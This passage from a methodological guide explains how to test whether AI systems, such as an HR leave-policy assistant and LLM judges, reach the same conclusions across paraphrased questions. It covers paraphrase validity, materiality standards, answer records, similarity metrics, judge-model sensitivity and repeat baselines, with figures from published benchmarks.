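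The distortion gets worse when two systems are compared. Suppose a second system wrongly changes its conclusion on 6% of valid paraphrases, but responds to only half as many of the changed facts as the first system ($h = 0.25$). Its reported rate is $0.9 \times 0.06 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.079$, or 7.9%. It looks more reliable than the first system partly because it misses changes such as an added approval or a missing "employee".

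In principle, a tester could estimate $i$ and $h$ from a sample and solve the equation for $v$. But if an audit of 50 paraphrases finds five invalid ones, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. Even if $h$ is known to be one half, a reported rate of 8.6% would then be compatible with any true rate from zero to 6.7%. A small audit can reveal that a test is contaminated, but its estimates are too imprecise to correct the result.

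### A check that is too strict

Rejecting every doubtful paraphrase can hide real failures, because a strict check tends to first remove the rewordings that differ most from the original question.

Suppose that the 900 valid paraphrases in the example consist of 600 near-copies, on which the system fails 1% of the time, and 300 bolder rewordings, on which it fails 10% of the time. That gives 36 failures, or 4% as before. Now a strict filter removes all 100 invalid paraphrases, but also 240 of the bolder valid ones:

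| Check | Paraphrases kept | Failures counted | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 86 | 8.6% |
| Perfect | 900 | 36 | 4.0% |
| Too strict | 660 | 12 | 1.8% |

Every failure that the strict test counts is genuine, and it still reports less than half the true rate.

AUGMENT's filters rejected 24% of the African American English paraphrases that the annotators had approved, compared with 10% of the formal ones. A test filtered this way has fewer chances to reveal that a system handles dialect badly. The annotators had no formal expertise in the dialect, however, so their approvals may also be unreliable.

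The repair to JudgeSense had a similar drawback, because it removed the pairs with a reversed template. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that these pairs are among the hardest, and that leaving them out can only make models look more consistent. They wrote a program to convert reversed answers before comparing them, but the new version has no reversed templates to use it on. A policy test has less need to leave out reversed questions, because the tester compares full conclusions rather than the words "yes" and "no".

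A tester can look for signs that the check is too strict by reading a random sample of the paraphrases it rejected, just as an auditor reads a sample of those it accepted. Reporting how many paraphrases of each type it rejected also helps.

### When failures are as rare as checking errors

Faghih and colleagues used their stricter check, which adds a second judge model, to test whether their results on the GSM8K word problems depended on the filter. For some of the models, the table shows the mismatch rate, which is the percentage of questions where the result for the original wording differs from the most common result across the wordings.

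| Tested model | One judge (8.44 paraphrases per question) | GPT-5.4-mini added (4.37) | GPT-5 added (7.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.34 | 23.14 | 22.53 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 17.70 | 19.15 | 18.78 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 13.68 | 12.62 | 13.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09 | 2.67 | 1.98 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 2.69 | 2.08 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66 | 2.18 | 1.35 |

Faghih and colleagues say the pattern holds under stricter filtering, in that average accuracy changes little but mismatch rates are substantial. This is convincing for the weak models, whose mismatch rates barely move and in some cases go up. But with GPT-5 as the second judge, GPT-4.1 loses about a third of its mismatches and GPT-4.1-mini about half.

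The difference makes sense if invalid paraphrases add roughly the same amount to every model's rate, because one percentage point is a much larger share of a 3% rate than of an 18% rate. GPT-4.1's fall is a net change of roughly 11 questions out of about 989, so chance may also have contributed.

The number of paraphrases per question also changed, which can itself affect the mismatch rate. The most common result is less stable when it comes from four or five wordings than when it comes from nine. Under Faghih and colleagues' definition, the original wording also counts toward the most common result. With fewer paraphrases it has more weight, which lowers the mismatch rate. But this can't be the main reason the rates fell, because GPT-5.4-mini removed far more paraphrases than GPT-5 did, yet the three GPT models' rates fell less.

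A likelier explanation is that GPT-5 was better at finding paraphrases that had changed the problem. But it may also have rejected some valid paraphrases because they confused it, and those could be the same ones that confuse GPT-4.1. In that case, the lower figure would be the misleading one. The published rates can't settle this. Someone would have to read the rejected paraphrases of the questions where GPT-4.1's mismatch disappeared, which is a small job.

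Human annotators disagreed with the original check on GSM8K 7.6% of the time, more than twice GPT-4.1's mismatch rate. Under the stricter checks they disagreed about 2.3% of the time, still more than the 1.98% and 1.35% that the test then reported. These rates aren't directly comparable, because one bad paraphrase out of eight seldom changes the most common result. But a single bad paraphrase can change a measure that counts any disagreement within a set. If 7.6% of paraphrases were invalid and spread at random, about half the sets would contain at least one.

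Testing a better system requires a set with fewer invalid paraphrases. If a system fails on 2% of valid paraphrases and rightly changes its conclusion on half the invalid ones, then keeping false alarms below a tenth of all reported failures requires fewer than one invalid paraphrase in 200. Confirming that rate by audit would mean reading nearly 700 paraphrases and finding no invalid ones.

Reviewing only the disagreements takes less work than checking every paraphrase beforehand. At a failure rate of 2%, a set of 1,000 paraphrases produces only a few dozen disagreements. A second reviewer can read all of them, mixed with an equal number of paraphrases that did not change the conclusion, without being told which are which. The invalid paraphrases that nobody reviews still count as passes, but they lower the measured failure rate only slightly. In the example with 1,000 paraphrases, removing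 only the 50 false alarms would leave 36 failures out of 950, or 3.8% instead of the true 4%.

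## Deciding whether two answers reach the same conclusion

The wording of two answers is a poor guide to whether they agree, so the tester needs a rule for which differences count and a way to apply it to hundreds of pairs.

### What "material" means

The word "material" comes from securities law and auditing. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). TSC and its prospective buyer, National, had sent TSC's shareholders a document recommending that they approve the sale. A shareholder sued because the document left out facts about National's influence over TSC. Under the Court's test, a missing fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders would find it important when they decide how to vote.

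A lower court had defined material facts as all those that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because companies afraid of being sued would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". A paraphrase test with the same standard would have a similar effect, because nearly every pair of answers differs in something that an employee might care about. A developer could pass the test only by making the system recite the whole handbook every time.

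The Court also judged each omission against everything else the shareholders knew, which it called the "total mix" of information. The document hadn't mentioned that National's president chaired TSC's board. But it had prominently disclosed that National owned 34% of TSC and had nominated half of its directors, so the Court did not treat the omission as obviously material. A tester should likewise read the whole answer. An answer that leaves out the words "in writing" but tells the employee to get a signed carry-over form from the line manager omits nothing material.

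To apply the U.S. Supreme Court's test to a policy answer, a tester replaces the reasonable shareholder with a reasonable person who has exactly the stated facts, and the vote with whatever that person does next. The definition used here is stricter than the Court's, because a difference counts only if it would change what the asker does. The Court did not require proof that anyone would have voted differently, partly because nobody can establish that with certainty afterwards. A tester can judge the effect of a difference more easily, since a policy answer usually tells the asker what to do. When it was doubtful whether a difference mattered, the Court favoured the people the rule protects. For a tester, this means marking the pair as a possible change and giving it to a second reader.

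*Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), issued by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, allows auditors to use a numerical threshold, such as treating errors below 5% as immaterial, only as a first step in this judgement. A smaller error can still be material, for example if it turns a loss into a profit. Under the leave policy, an answer that gives the deadline as 31 December instead of "before 31 December" is wrong by only one day, but an employee who gets approval on the 31st loses the leave.

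The staff add that one material error doesn't cancel another. A company that overstates its revenue can't make its accounts sound by overstating its expenses by the same amount. Similarly, a tester shouldn't average over the parts of an answer. If two answers agree on the amount, the deadline and the steps but give opposite verdicts, the tester should count them as inconsistent, not as 75% consistent.

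Munter (2022), in a statement published by the SEC, asks companies to assess errors from a reasonable investor's perspective rather than their own. In a policy test, reviewers can easily make the mistake of judging answers from their own perspective. For example, an HR officer who knows that managers always approve carry-over may consider it trivial if an answer omits the need for approval. But the employee doesn't know this and would still lose the days without written approval.

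### A record of each answer

A reader who compares two free-text answers directly may be swayed by their style. It is more reliable to fill in a short record with the same fields for each answer, without looking at the other, and then compare the records. The record below is for the system's reply to the seed question, "Yes. You can carry over all four days, provided that your line manager approves in writing before 31 December."

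| Field | What to enter | Entry for this reply |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Yes, no, depends or cannot tell | Depends |
| Conditions | Requirements that the stated facts leave open | The line manager approves in writing |
| Amounts and deadlines | Figures and dates the asker would act on | Four days; approval before 31 December |
| Required steps | What the asker has to do | Ask the line manager for written approval |
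| Provision relied on | The rule the answer cites or applies | The policy's second sentence |

The replies "Yes, if your manager approves", "No, unless your manager approves" and "It depends on your manager's approval" all get the verdict "depends", with the same condition. The opening "Yes" or "No" doesn't change the verdict, because the employee hasn't yet met the condition. In strict logic, "if" makes approval sufficient and "unless" makes it only necessary, but an employee would ask for approval after reading either. "It depends on your circumstances" names no condition, so the tester should record it as "cannot tell".

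Two answers reach different conclusions if their verdicts differ. They also do so if only one includes a condition that is still open, or if one requires written approval and the other accepts any approval. A different deadline also changes the conclusion, even if the wrong date is earlier than the right one, because an employee who reads on 10 December that the deadline was 1 December will give up although there is still time.

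Differences in length, tone, order and reasons don't count, and neither does leaving out a condition that the asker already meets. For example, if the employee has two years of service, an answer can omit the 12-month service requirement. An answer also doesn't need to spell out a step that follows from a condition it states. "If your line manager approves in writing" already implies that somebody has to ask for approval.

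Errors that don't affect this asker are harder to classify. Suppose employees can carry over up to five days, but an answer gives the limit as ten. Someone with four days would do the same thing in either case, so by the definition, the conclusion hasn't changed. The tester should still note the error, since an employee with eight days would lose three by relying on it. A contrast question with eight days would expose it.

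Two answers that rely on different provisions can still count as reaching the same conclusion. The record includes the provision because one of the answers may rely on the wrong one. For example, if a paraphrase leads the system to the rule on study leave, and that rule happens to require the same approval, the test passes by luck.

### Refusals, hedges and questions back

A refusal, such as "I can't advise on individual leave requests, please contact HR", gives no verdict, so the tester records the verdict as "cannot tell" and the next step as contacting HR. If the system answers the seed but refuses a paraphrase, the conclusion has changed, because employees who asked the two versions would do different things. An employee who gets a refusal has to phone HR, whereas one who gets a false "no" loses four days, so a test report should count changes to and from a refusal separately from contradictions.

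A cautious phrase in an answer matters only if it gives the asker something to find out or do, which "policies can change" does not. "Subject to approval" tells the asker that approval is needed, but it doesn't match the full condition because it omits who has to approve, in what form and by when. Words such as "probably" and "should" don't change the verdict unless they would change what the asker does.

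When the system replies with a question, it has not reached a conclusion. The tester can send a fixed response that adds no facts, such as "I don't know yet. Please tell me what applies in each case", and record the answer that follows. The tester has to use the same response for the whole paraphrase set, because replying "yes, she approved it" in one conversation would add a fact that the others lack. If the system asks how long the employee has worked there, it has overlooked a stated fact, which is worth recording even if its final answer is right.

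Here are five answers that the system might give to paraphrases of the leave question:

| Answer to a paraphrase | What the record contains | Same conclusion as the reply to the seed? |
|---|---|---|
| "No, not automatically. Your four days lapse on 31 December unless your line manager approves the carry-over in writing before then." | Depends, with the same condition and deadline | Yes |
| "You can carry over up to five days with your line manager's written approval, which you need before 31 December. Your two years of service are more than enough." | Depends, with the same condition and deadline; the five-day limit doesn't affect four days | Yes |
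| "Yes. You can carry over all four days, provided that your line manager approves before 31 December." | Depends, but any approval will do | No |
| "You should be able to carry them over, but please check with HR." | Yes, with no condition or deadline; one step, to check with HR | No |
| "Has your line manager approved this in writing?" | No verdict yet | Undecided until the tester responds |

The answer that omits "in writing" is the most dangerous of the five, because an employee could follow it exactly, get the manager's spoken approval, and still lose the leave. The answer that mentions HR is less complete but probably does less harm, because anyone who follows its advice before 31 December will learn about the condition.

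### Why similar wording proves little

Filling in records takes time, so testers often use a program to compare the answers directly. The simplest method is exact match, which accepts two answers only if they are identical. It would reject both of the equivalent answers in the table.

Word overlap is more forgiving. The usual measure is the $F_1$ score, which for two answers of $m$ and $n$ words with $s$ words in common is

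$$F_1 = \frac{2s}{m+n}$$

It is 1 for two answers with the same words and 0 for two answers with no words in common. On answers about the leave question, it puts the pairs in almost the reverse of the right order:

| Pair of answers | $F_1$ | Same conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| "Your four unused days will carry over to next year." and "Your four unused days will not carry over to next year." | 0.95 | No |
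| The reply to the seed, with and without "in writing" | 0.94 | No |
| The reply to the seed and "Yes. You can carry over all four days." | 0.59 | No |
| The reply to the seed and "As long as you get written approval from your line manager before 31 December, your four days will move into next year." | 0.44 | Yes |

No $F_1$ pass mark can separate these pairs correctly, because any mark low enough to accept the equivalent answer also accepts the other three. "Not" reverses the advice, but it is only one word in eleven, and $F_1$ gives it the same weight as "to".

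Embedding similarity, the cosine score described earlier for questions, accounts for synonyms, so "written approval" and "approves in writing" would score as close. But it has the same trouble with small words. In a crude model that gives each word its own independent direction and adds the directions up, the first pair in the table would have a cosine of $\sqrt{10/11} \approx 0.95$. Real embedding models also account for context and word order, but the shared subject and wording probably keep the score high, as they do for questions.

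Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, collected over 23,000 human judgements of answers that several systems gave to questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The weaknesses they found in $F_1$ include a false impression of degrees. A score of 0.94 suggests a nearly right answer, even though an employee who gets only spoken approval loses all four days. $F_1$ also ignores the question. "30 December" and "31 December" share half their words, so they get the same score whether the question asks for the month, which matches, or the day, which doesn't.

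Bulian and colleagues replaced word-overlap scoring with ratings from people, who judged whether an answer was equivalent to the reference answer or better. They then trained a small language model to imitate those ratings. The ratings apply in one direction only, which suits a comparison with an answer key. A paraphrase test has no reference answer, so the result could depend on which answer is treated as the reference. A rater who took a bare "yes" as the reference would accept "Yes, if your line manager approves in writing before 31 December" as an improvement, but would reject the pair if the roles were reversed. A tester who uses such ratings should collect them in both directions and require both to pass.

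### Entailment between answers

Bidirectional entailment works better on answers than on questions, because answers are mostly statements. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used it in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* to find questions on which a model was making things up. They had the model answer each question several times, grouped the answers that entailed each other in the context of the question, and measured how widely the answers spread across the groups. Many groups meant that the model kept changing its claims, not just its wording.

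The same grouping can compare answers across a paraphrase set, and it catches a lost condition that word overlap misses. If the employee can carry the days over unconditionally, they can also do so with the manager's approval, but the reverse doesn't follow. Entailment holds in only one direction, so the check reports a difference.

The comparison has to include the question each answer responds to, because a "yes" to one wording can mean the same as a "no" to its reverse.

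The entailment check is too strict for long answers. If only one answer adds that the company wants staff to rest, the other doesn't entail that sentence, so the check reports a difference even though it wouldn't affect what any employee does. Running the check on the records instead of the full answers removes most of these false alarms.

### Judge models and what they correct

A judge model can compare the two answers using a definition of "material" in its instructions. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice between rigid scoring and a judge affects test results. They tested seven models, all since superseded, on six sets of questions with 12 prompt templates. The templates changed the instructions and the answer format, for example from lettered to numbered options, but not the question.

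On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the rigid method took the option to which the model gave the highest probability, without reading the model's written answer. Under this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a judge model read the written answers and compared them with the key, the standard deviation was half a point. The judge also made the ranking of the models more consistent. For the four models that both methods could score, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

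Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the sensitivity in earlier reports comes from the scoring rather than the models. That is convincing for average accuracy, but their human check leaves room for doubt about individual answers. Annotators read the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. The answers were either all right or all wrong for only 73% of the questions, and for only 52% of the hardest science questions. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average, but each wrong answer still affects the employee who receives it.

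The study also gives some support to structured comparison. On mathematics problems, the rule-based method simplified each answer and tested whether the two expressions were equal. Its rankings were as stable as the judge's (0.96 for both). The verdicts, dates and amounts in an answer record are similarly easy to standardise, so a program can compare them, while a judge or a person compares the conditions.

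One of the judge's instructions in that study would be dangerous in a policy test. For the hardest science questions, Hua and colleagues told it to ignore all explanation and look only at the final answer. In a policy answer, the condition often stands in the explanation: "Yes. Two years of service is enough, and once your manager has signed it off in writing, the days are yours." A judge that ignored everything after "Yes" would miss the approval. A safer instruction is:

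> Here are two questions with the same stated facts, each with its answer. List everything a person with exactly these facts would do differently after reading one answer rather than the other. If the list is empty, the conclusions are the same.

### How far judge models depend on their own instructions

That instruction has paraphrases too, and a judge may decide differently if the tester uses another one. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with five judge models on 12 datasets, using five wordings of each instruction. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When they repeated an identical instruction five times, the judges scored 0.89. With reworded instructions, agreement fell to 0.24 by the study's headline figure and 0.40 on average across its main results. (JudgeSense,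 the benchmark with the faulty template, measures the same kind of sensitivity.)

The task closest to comparing conclusions was grading an answer from 1 to 5 against a reference, where average agreement was 0.47. Agreement ranged from 0.20 with Qwen3-VL as the judge to 0.85 with GPT-oss-120B, so a tester can avoid much of the problem by choosing the judge well. On one dataset, the wording of the instruction often determined which of four answering models ranked first.

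This doesn't contradict Hua and colleagues, who reworded the prompts given to the tested models but kept the judge's instructions fixed. A judge's results can be steady under one set of instructions and still change if those instructions are reworded.

Some of the instability may come from instructions that weren't quite equivalent. Under one version, the grader judges whether a response is "understandable", and under another, whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a higher standard. Human annotators rated how equivalent the instructions were, giving an average of 76 out of 100. But people who graded answers under the same reworded instructions reached a kappa of 0.80, so differences in meaning are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

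High agreement on yes/no judgements doesn't show that they are safer than a five-point scale. The original instruction gave the same yes/no result as most of the five wordings in 94.7% of cases, but kappa was only about 0.21, even lower than for the scales. Agreement can be high while kappa is low if nearly all the judgements are the same, because two careless judges would then agree most of the time.

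A good system rarely changes its conclusion when a question is paraphrased. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 pairs of answers really differ in their conclusions, and an automated judge misreads 5% of the pairs that differ and 5% of those that don't. It finds 38 of the 40 but also reports 48 pairs that don't differ, so more than half of its reports are false alarms. A person can read all 86 reported pairs in an afternoon, and should also read a sample of the pairs that the judge passed, to look for differences it missed.

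Subasic and colleagues recommend asking the judge in several wordings and keeping a judgement only when more than half of the wordings produce it. On all three datasets with public human ratings, this matched the ratings better than averaging did, though on one of them only slightly. Part of the gain comes from discarding the difficult cases. When they kept those cases and used the average for them, the method beat plain averaging on only one dataset. In a paraphrase test, disagreements between wordings are most useful for choosing which pairs of answers a person should read.

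### A changed format is not a changed conclusion

Many systems must reply in a fixed format, such as JSON, so that another program can process the answer. A rewording can break the format without changing the decision. Maiti and Chowdhury's *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* tested eight small open models, which had to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and reply in JSON. Each model received a basic instruction and three rewordings of it, each run three times.

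Maiti and Chowdhury found that 98.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's replies contained readable JSON with the basic instruction, but only 31.2% did with one of the rewordings. In a published example, the model correctly chose "Sports" both times but left out the brackets around a list. The category under that rewording matched the original for 94.1% of the items. When the basic instruction was repeated unchanged, the category stayed the same in all three runs for 97.7%. A tester who counted every unreadable reply as a changed conclusion would therefore report a change for about 69% of the items, although the category failed to match for about 6%.

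When the instruction was reworded, one model, Olmo-3, matched its original category only 20% to 35% of the time. But its category was stable for only 34% of the items even when the instruction stayed the same, so the wording was probably not the main cause of the inconsistency. These figures mix changed decisions with missing ones, because a reply without a recognisable category can't match anything. An answer record separates the two by giving a missing verdict its own entry.

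Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, report a more drastic loss of format. They reworded each of 150 requests in five ways and gave them to five compact models. Where the original request asked for a bare label or a single choice, about 22% of the replies to the rewordings contained the correct label, and about 78% contained none of the permitted labels. The models had switched to conversational prose, which an exact-match program marks as wrong.

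The 78% is not a rate of changed conclusions, because a reply can give a clear verdict without using a permitted label. For example, a model told to answer "approved" or "refused" might reply "You're fine to take those days in January". Other replies may give no verdict at all, and you have to read the replies to tell the two kinds apart. A label may also be missing because the rewording dropped the instruction to reply with one word. In that case, prose is a sensible response, and the rewording isn't a valid paraphrase of the whole request.

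Liu and Meng combine the consistency of the answers, their embedding similarity and the stability of their length into one score. A policy tester should measure these separately, because an answer that grows from one sentence to four can still give the same advice. When a program acts on the reply, the tester should also count format errors separately, because a leave system that can't parse the answer won't book the four days, even if the conclusion is correct.

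## Measuring changed conclusions and separating them from chance

Once every answer has a record, the tester can count how often the conclusion changed, but the count depends heavily on the measure. The invented results below come from five seed questions about the leave policy, each with four valid paraphrases (P1 to P4). "If approved" means "yes, if the line manager approves in writing before 31 December".

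| Question | Correct conclusion | Seed | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four days, two years of service | If approved | If approved | If approved | If approved | If approved | If approved |
| Only eight months of service by 31 December | No | No | No | If approved | If approved | If approved |
| Seven unused days | Five, if approved | Seven, if approved | Five, if approved | Five, if approved | Five, if approved | Five, if approved |
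| Manager approved in writing on 1 December | Yes | Yes | If approved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager agreed by phone | If approved | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Let $n$ be the number of wordings in a set (here five), $n_l$ the number of answers with conclusion $l$, and $p_l = n_l/n$ their share. Let $p_*$ be the share with the correct conclusion, $c_0$ the seed's conclusion, and $m$ the most common conclusion. Each formula below gives a value for one set, and the result is the average over the five sets.

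| Measure | Value for one set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | $\sum_l n_l(n_l-1) \,/\, n(n-1)$ | 64% |
| Any disagreement | 1 if the answers have more than one conclusion, otherwise 0 | 80% |
| Seed–majority mismatch | 1 if $c_0 \neq m$, otherwise 0 | 40% |
| Average accuracy | $p_*$ | 60% |
| Accuracy on every wording | 1 if $p_* = 1$, otherwise 0 | 20% |
| Accuracy on at least one wording | 1 if $p_* > 0$, otherwise 0 | 80% |
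| Normalised entropy | $-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_l p_l \log p_l$ | 0.27 |

For the question about eight months of service, two answers are "no" and three are "if approved", so four of the ten pairs agree. The majority contradicts the seed, which makes this set a mismatch. Its entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over different conclusions, is 0.42 on a scale from 0 (all the same) to 1 (all different).

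Faghih and colleagues use versions of all these measures. Their pairwise measure is $1 - \sum_l p_l^2$, the chance that two randomly drawn wordings get different labels. The same wording can be drawn twice, which never produces a disagreement, so the formula gives 29% for the table instead of 36%. The gap shrinks as the sets get larger.

Pairwise agreement is the best single measure for a typical user, because it estimates how often two people who ask the same thing in different words get the same conclusion. The mismatch rate doesn't count changes that stay in the minority, such as the "no" to the employee whose manager agreed by phone. The share of sets with any disagreement counts them, but it also rises with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase has an independent 3% chance of changing the conclusion, the chance of at least one change is 11% with four paraphrases and $1 - 0.97^{10}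 = 26\%$ with ten, so two tests are comparable on this measure only if their sets are the same size.

Accuracy on at least one wording can overstate what a system knows when a question has only a few possible answers, as policy questions often do. Faghih and colleagues treat this measure as a sign of knowledge that a model has but doesn't reliably use, because a lucky guess is very unlikely when a question has thousands of possible answers. On yes-or-no questions, a system that tossed a coin for each of five wordings would be right at least once on 97% of them and right every time on 3%.

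### Why accuracy can stay flat while answers change

In the invented results, the system is right on three of the five seeds, and also on exactly three of the five questions in every paraphrase column. A tester who reported only accuracy would see 60% five times and conclude that wording makes no difference. But between the seed and P2, the system loses the question about eight months of service and gains the one about seven days. If $g$ is the share of questions gained and $\ell$ the share lost, then

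$$A_{\text{paraphrase}} - A_{\text{seed}} = g - \ell, \qquad \text{share that changed between right and wrong} = g + \ell$$

Here the difference is zero and the sum is 40%. Faghih and colleagues explain the small accuracy changes in their results this way, and for one model they found a 23% mismatch rate but no change in accuracy. Even $g + \ell$ does not count switches from one wrong conclusion to another, such as the phone question's change from "yes" to "no" in P4.

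Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, avoids part of this problem with a score called XParaCon. RoParQ consists of multiple-choice questions in three wordings: the original, a rewording by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To remove the effect of option order, Choi used eight random orders of the options, so each wording of a question has its own accuracy. The score takes the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the three accuracies for question $i$, averages it over all $N$ questions and converts it to a logarithm:

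$$\text{XParaCon} = -\log_2\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i\right)$$

A higher score means more consistency, and each extra point halves the average spread. On general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.19, an average spread of about 22 percentage points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.43, a spread of about 9 percentage points. Choi calculates the spread separately for each question, so a gain on one question can't cancel a loss on another.

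Changes can still cancel out within a question. If a model is right on only the first four of eight option orders under one wording and only the last four under another, its accuracy is 50% both times. The two wordings add nothing to the spread, even though the answer changed for every order. A model that picks a different wrong option for each wording also gets a spread of zero. This may partly explain why Mistral-7B looked more consistent than Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics (2.73 against 1.92), although its accuracy was only 34%, compared with 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

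The selection of questions also put Llama-3.1-8B at a disadvantage. Choi began with about 31,600 questions that met rules on length and format, and had the model answer all three wordings of each in all eight orders. A wording counted as "perfectly correct" if the model got it right in every order. Choi kept a question only if one or two of its wordings met this standard, which left about 10,300. A question could qualify because of one wrong answer out of 24, which might have been caused by the order of the options. This set is useful for studying failures, but it can't show how often they occur in ordinary use.

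Choi cites the model's similar accuracy on the three wordings as a sign that the paraphrases are good. But similar accuracy doesn't establish that each paraphrase kept its question's meaning, because some answers can change from right to wrong while others change from wrong to right.

### Asking the identical question again

None of these measures shows whether the wording caused a change, because a system may give different conclusions when the identical question is repeated. The tester therefore needs a repeat baseline, which is how often the system reaches the same conclusion across those repeats.

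The baseline can be surprisingly low. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) used 500 U.S. federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model changed the names and condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side. Three other models then decided which party should win, each receiving the identical text 20 times at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and zero should remove it.

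Blair-Stanek and Van Durme called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favour the same party:

| Model | Unstable questions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 of 500 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 of 500 | 50.4% |

They also gave 50 of the questions to o1, whose temperature users could not lower from 1.0, and it was unstable on 14. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, only different weightings of the arguments.

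These cases were chosen to be hard and had divided real judges, and newer models have since replaced all four that were tested. The rates also count a question as unstable if just one answer in 20 differs, and many of GPT-4o's and Gemini's unstable questions were close to unanimous. Most questions about a leave policy should be easier. But some rules, such as those requiring "reasonable notice", involve judgement, and the noise there could be considerable.

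Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measure stability as the share of a model's answers that favour the party it picks more often. A model that favours one party in 14 out of 20 answers has a stability of 70%. If its underlying probability of favouring that party is also 70%, and a tester asks the question once in each of two wordings, the two answers will differ $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42\%$ of the time even if the wording has no effect.

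The causes are hard to confirm in commercial models, but one candidate is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on the server and its workload. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and so change the rest of the answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these variations in token probabilities and concludes that models whose probabilities lie close to 0 or 1 are less sensitive to them. Short answers are also less affected, because they have fewer tokens that could change.

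Setting the temperature to zero therefore helps but isn't sufficient. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), doing so cut the rate at which GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on identical prompts from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. Some models don't offer the setting. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 doesn't, and repeated its test three times for that reason. It also makes sense to test an employer's system at the temperature its employees will get, even if that gives a lower baseline.

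Without repeated runs, a tester can't tell how many of the changed conclusions are due to wording and how many to chance. *Brittlebench* (2026) ran each wording only once, so it describes its estimate of the effect of wording as an upper bound. Faghih and colleagues relied on deterministic settings to exclude sampling noise, but for models behind a commercial service, some of the changes they counted may still be noise. This matters most where the measured rates are only 2% or 3%.

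Changing the wording usually has an effect beyond chance. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared repeated answers to one wording with answers to different wordings, both at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, answers differed in correctness more often when the wording changed. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rate was 6.6% with the same wording and 17.2% with different wordings, so chance could account for more than a third of the changes seen across wordings. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right, so few of its answers could change from right to wrong.

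A low baseline is itself a fault, because if two employees send the identical question and only one learns about the manager's approval, the other still loses four days of leave. The tester should report both the raw rate of changed conclusions, so the employer knows how far to trust the system, and the baseline, so the developer knows whether to look for a cause in the wording.

### JudgeSense: every wording asked twice

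The current version of JudgeSense, which Bellibatlu and colleagues rebuilt after a template with reversed answers spoiled the first, has the repeat baseline built in. It tests judge models rather than systems that answer users' questions, but the design would work for either. The benchmark has 880 items in four tasks:

- factuality: is a statement correct? (250 items)
- coherence: how well does a summary hold together, from 1 to 5? (250)
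- relevance: which of two passages suits a query better? (250)
- preference: which of two responses is better? (130)

Each of 25 models judges every item four times, twice under one wording of the instruction and twice under another. For example, one instruction asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and its partner whether it is "accurate". The statement itself stays the same. The effect of rewording is then

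$$\Delta = \text{agreement across wordings} - \text{agreement on repeats}$$

An effect of $-0.05$ means that rewording the instruction costs five percentage points of agreement more than simply asking again. To see what this measures, let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities that a model gives verdict $k$ under the two wordings. Two answers to different wordings agree with probability $\sum_k p_k q_k$. Two answers to the same wording agree with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$ or $\sum_k q_k^2$, so the repeats average $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k^2 + q_k^2)$. For one item the expected difference is

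$$\sum_k p_k q_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k^2 + q_k^2) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

Suppose a system answers the leave question correctly 90% of the time under one wording and 60% under another, and its wrong answers are always the same. Answers to the two different wordings agree 58% of the time, while repeated answers to the same wording agree 67% of the time on average, so $\Delta = -0.09$. This difference looks small even though the second wording makes a wrong answer four times as likely.

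The expected difference can never be positive, and almost any rewording changes a model's probabilities slightly, so a result below zero is nearly guaranteed and proves little. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore tested whether each effect was larger in magnitude than 0.02, the smallest they consider practically meaningful. They acknowledge that they chose this threshold after seeing the first model's results.

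| Task | Average effect | Larger than 0.02, counting by vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | −0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | −0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | −0.045 | Not established |
| Relevance | −0.034 | Not established |

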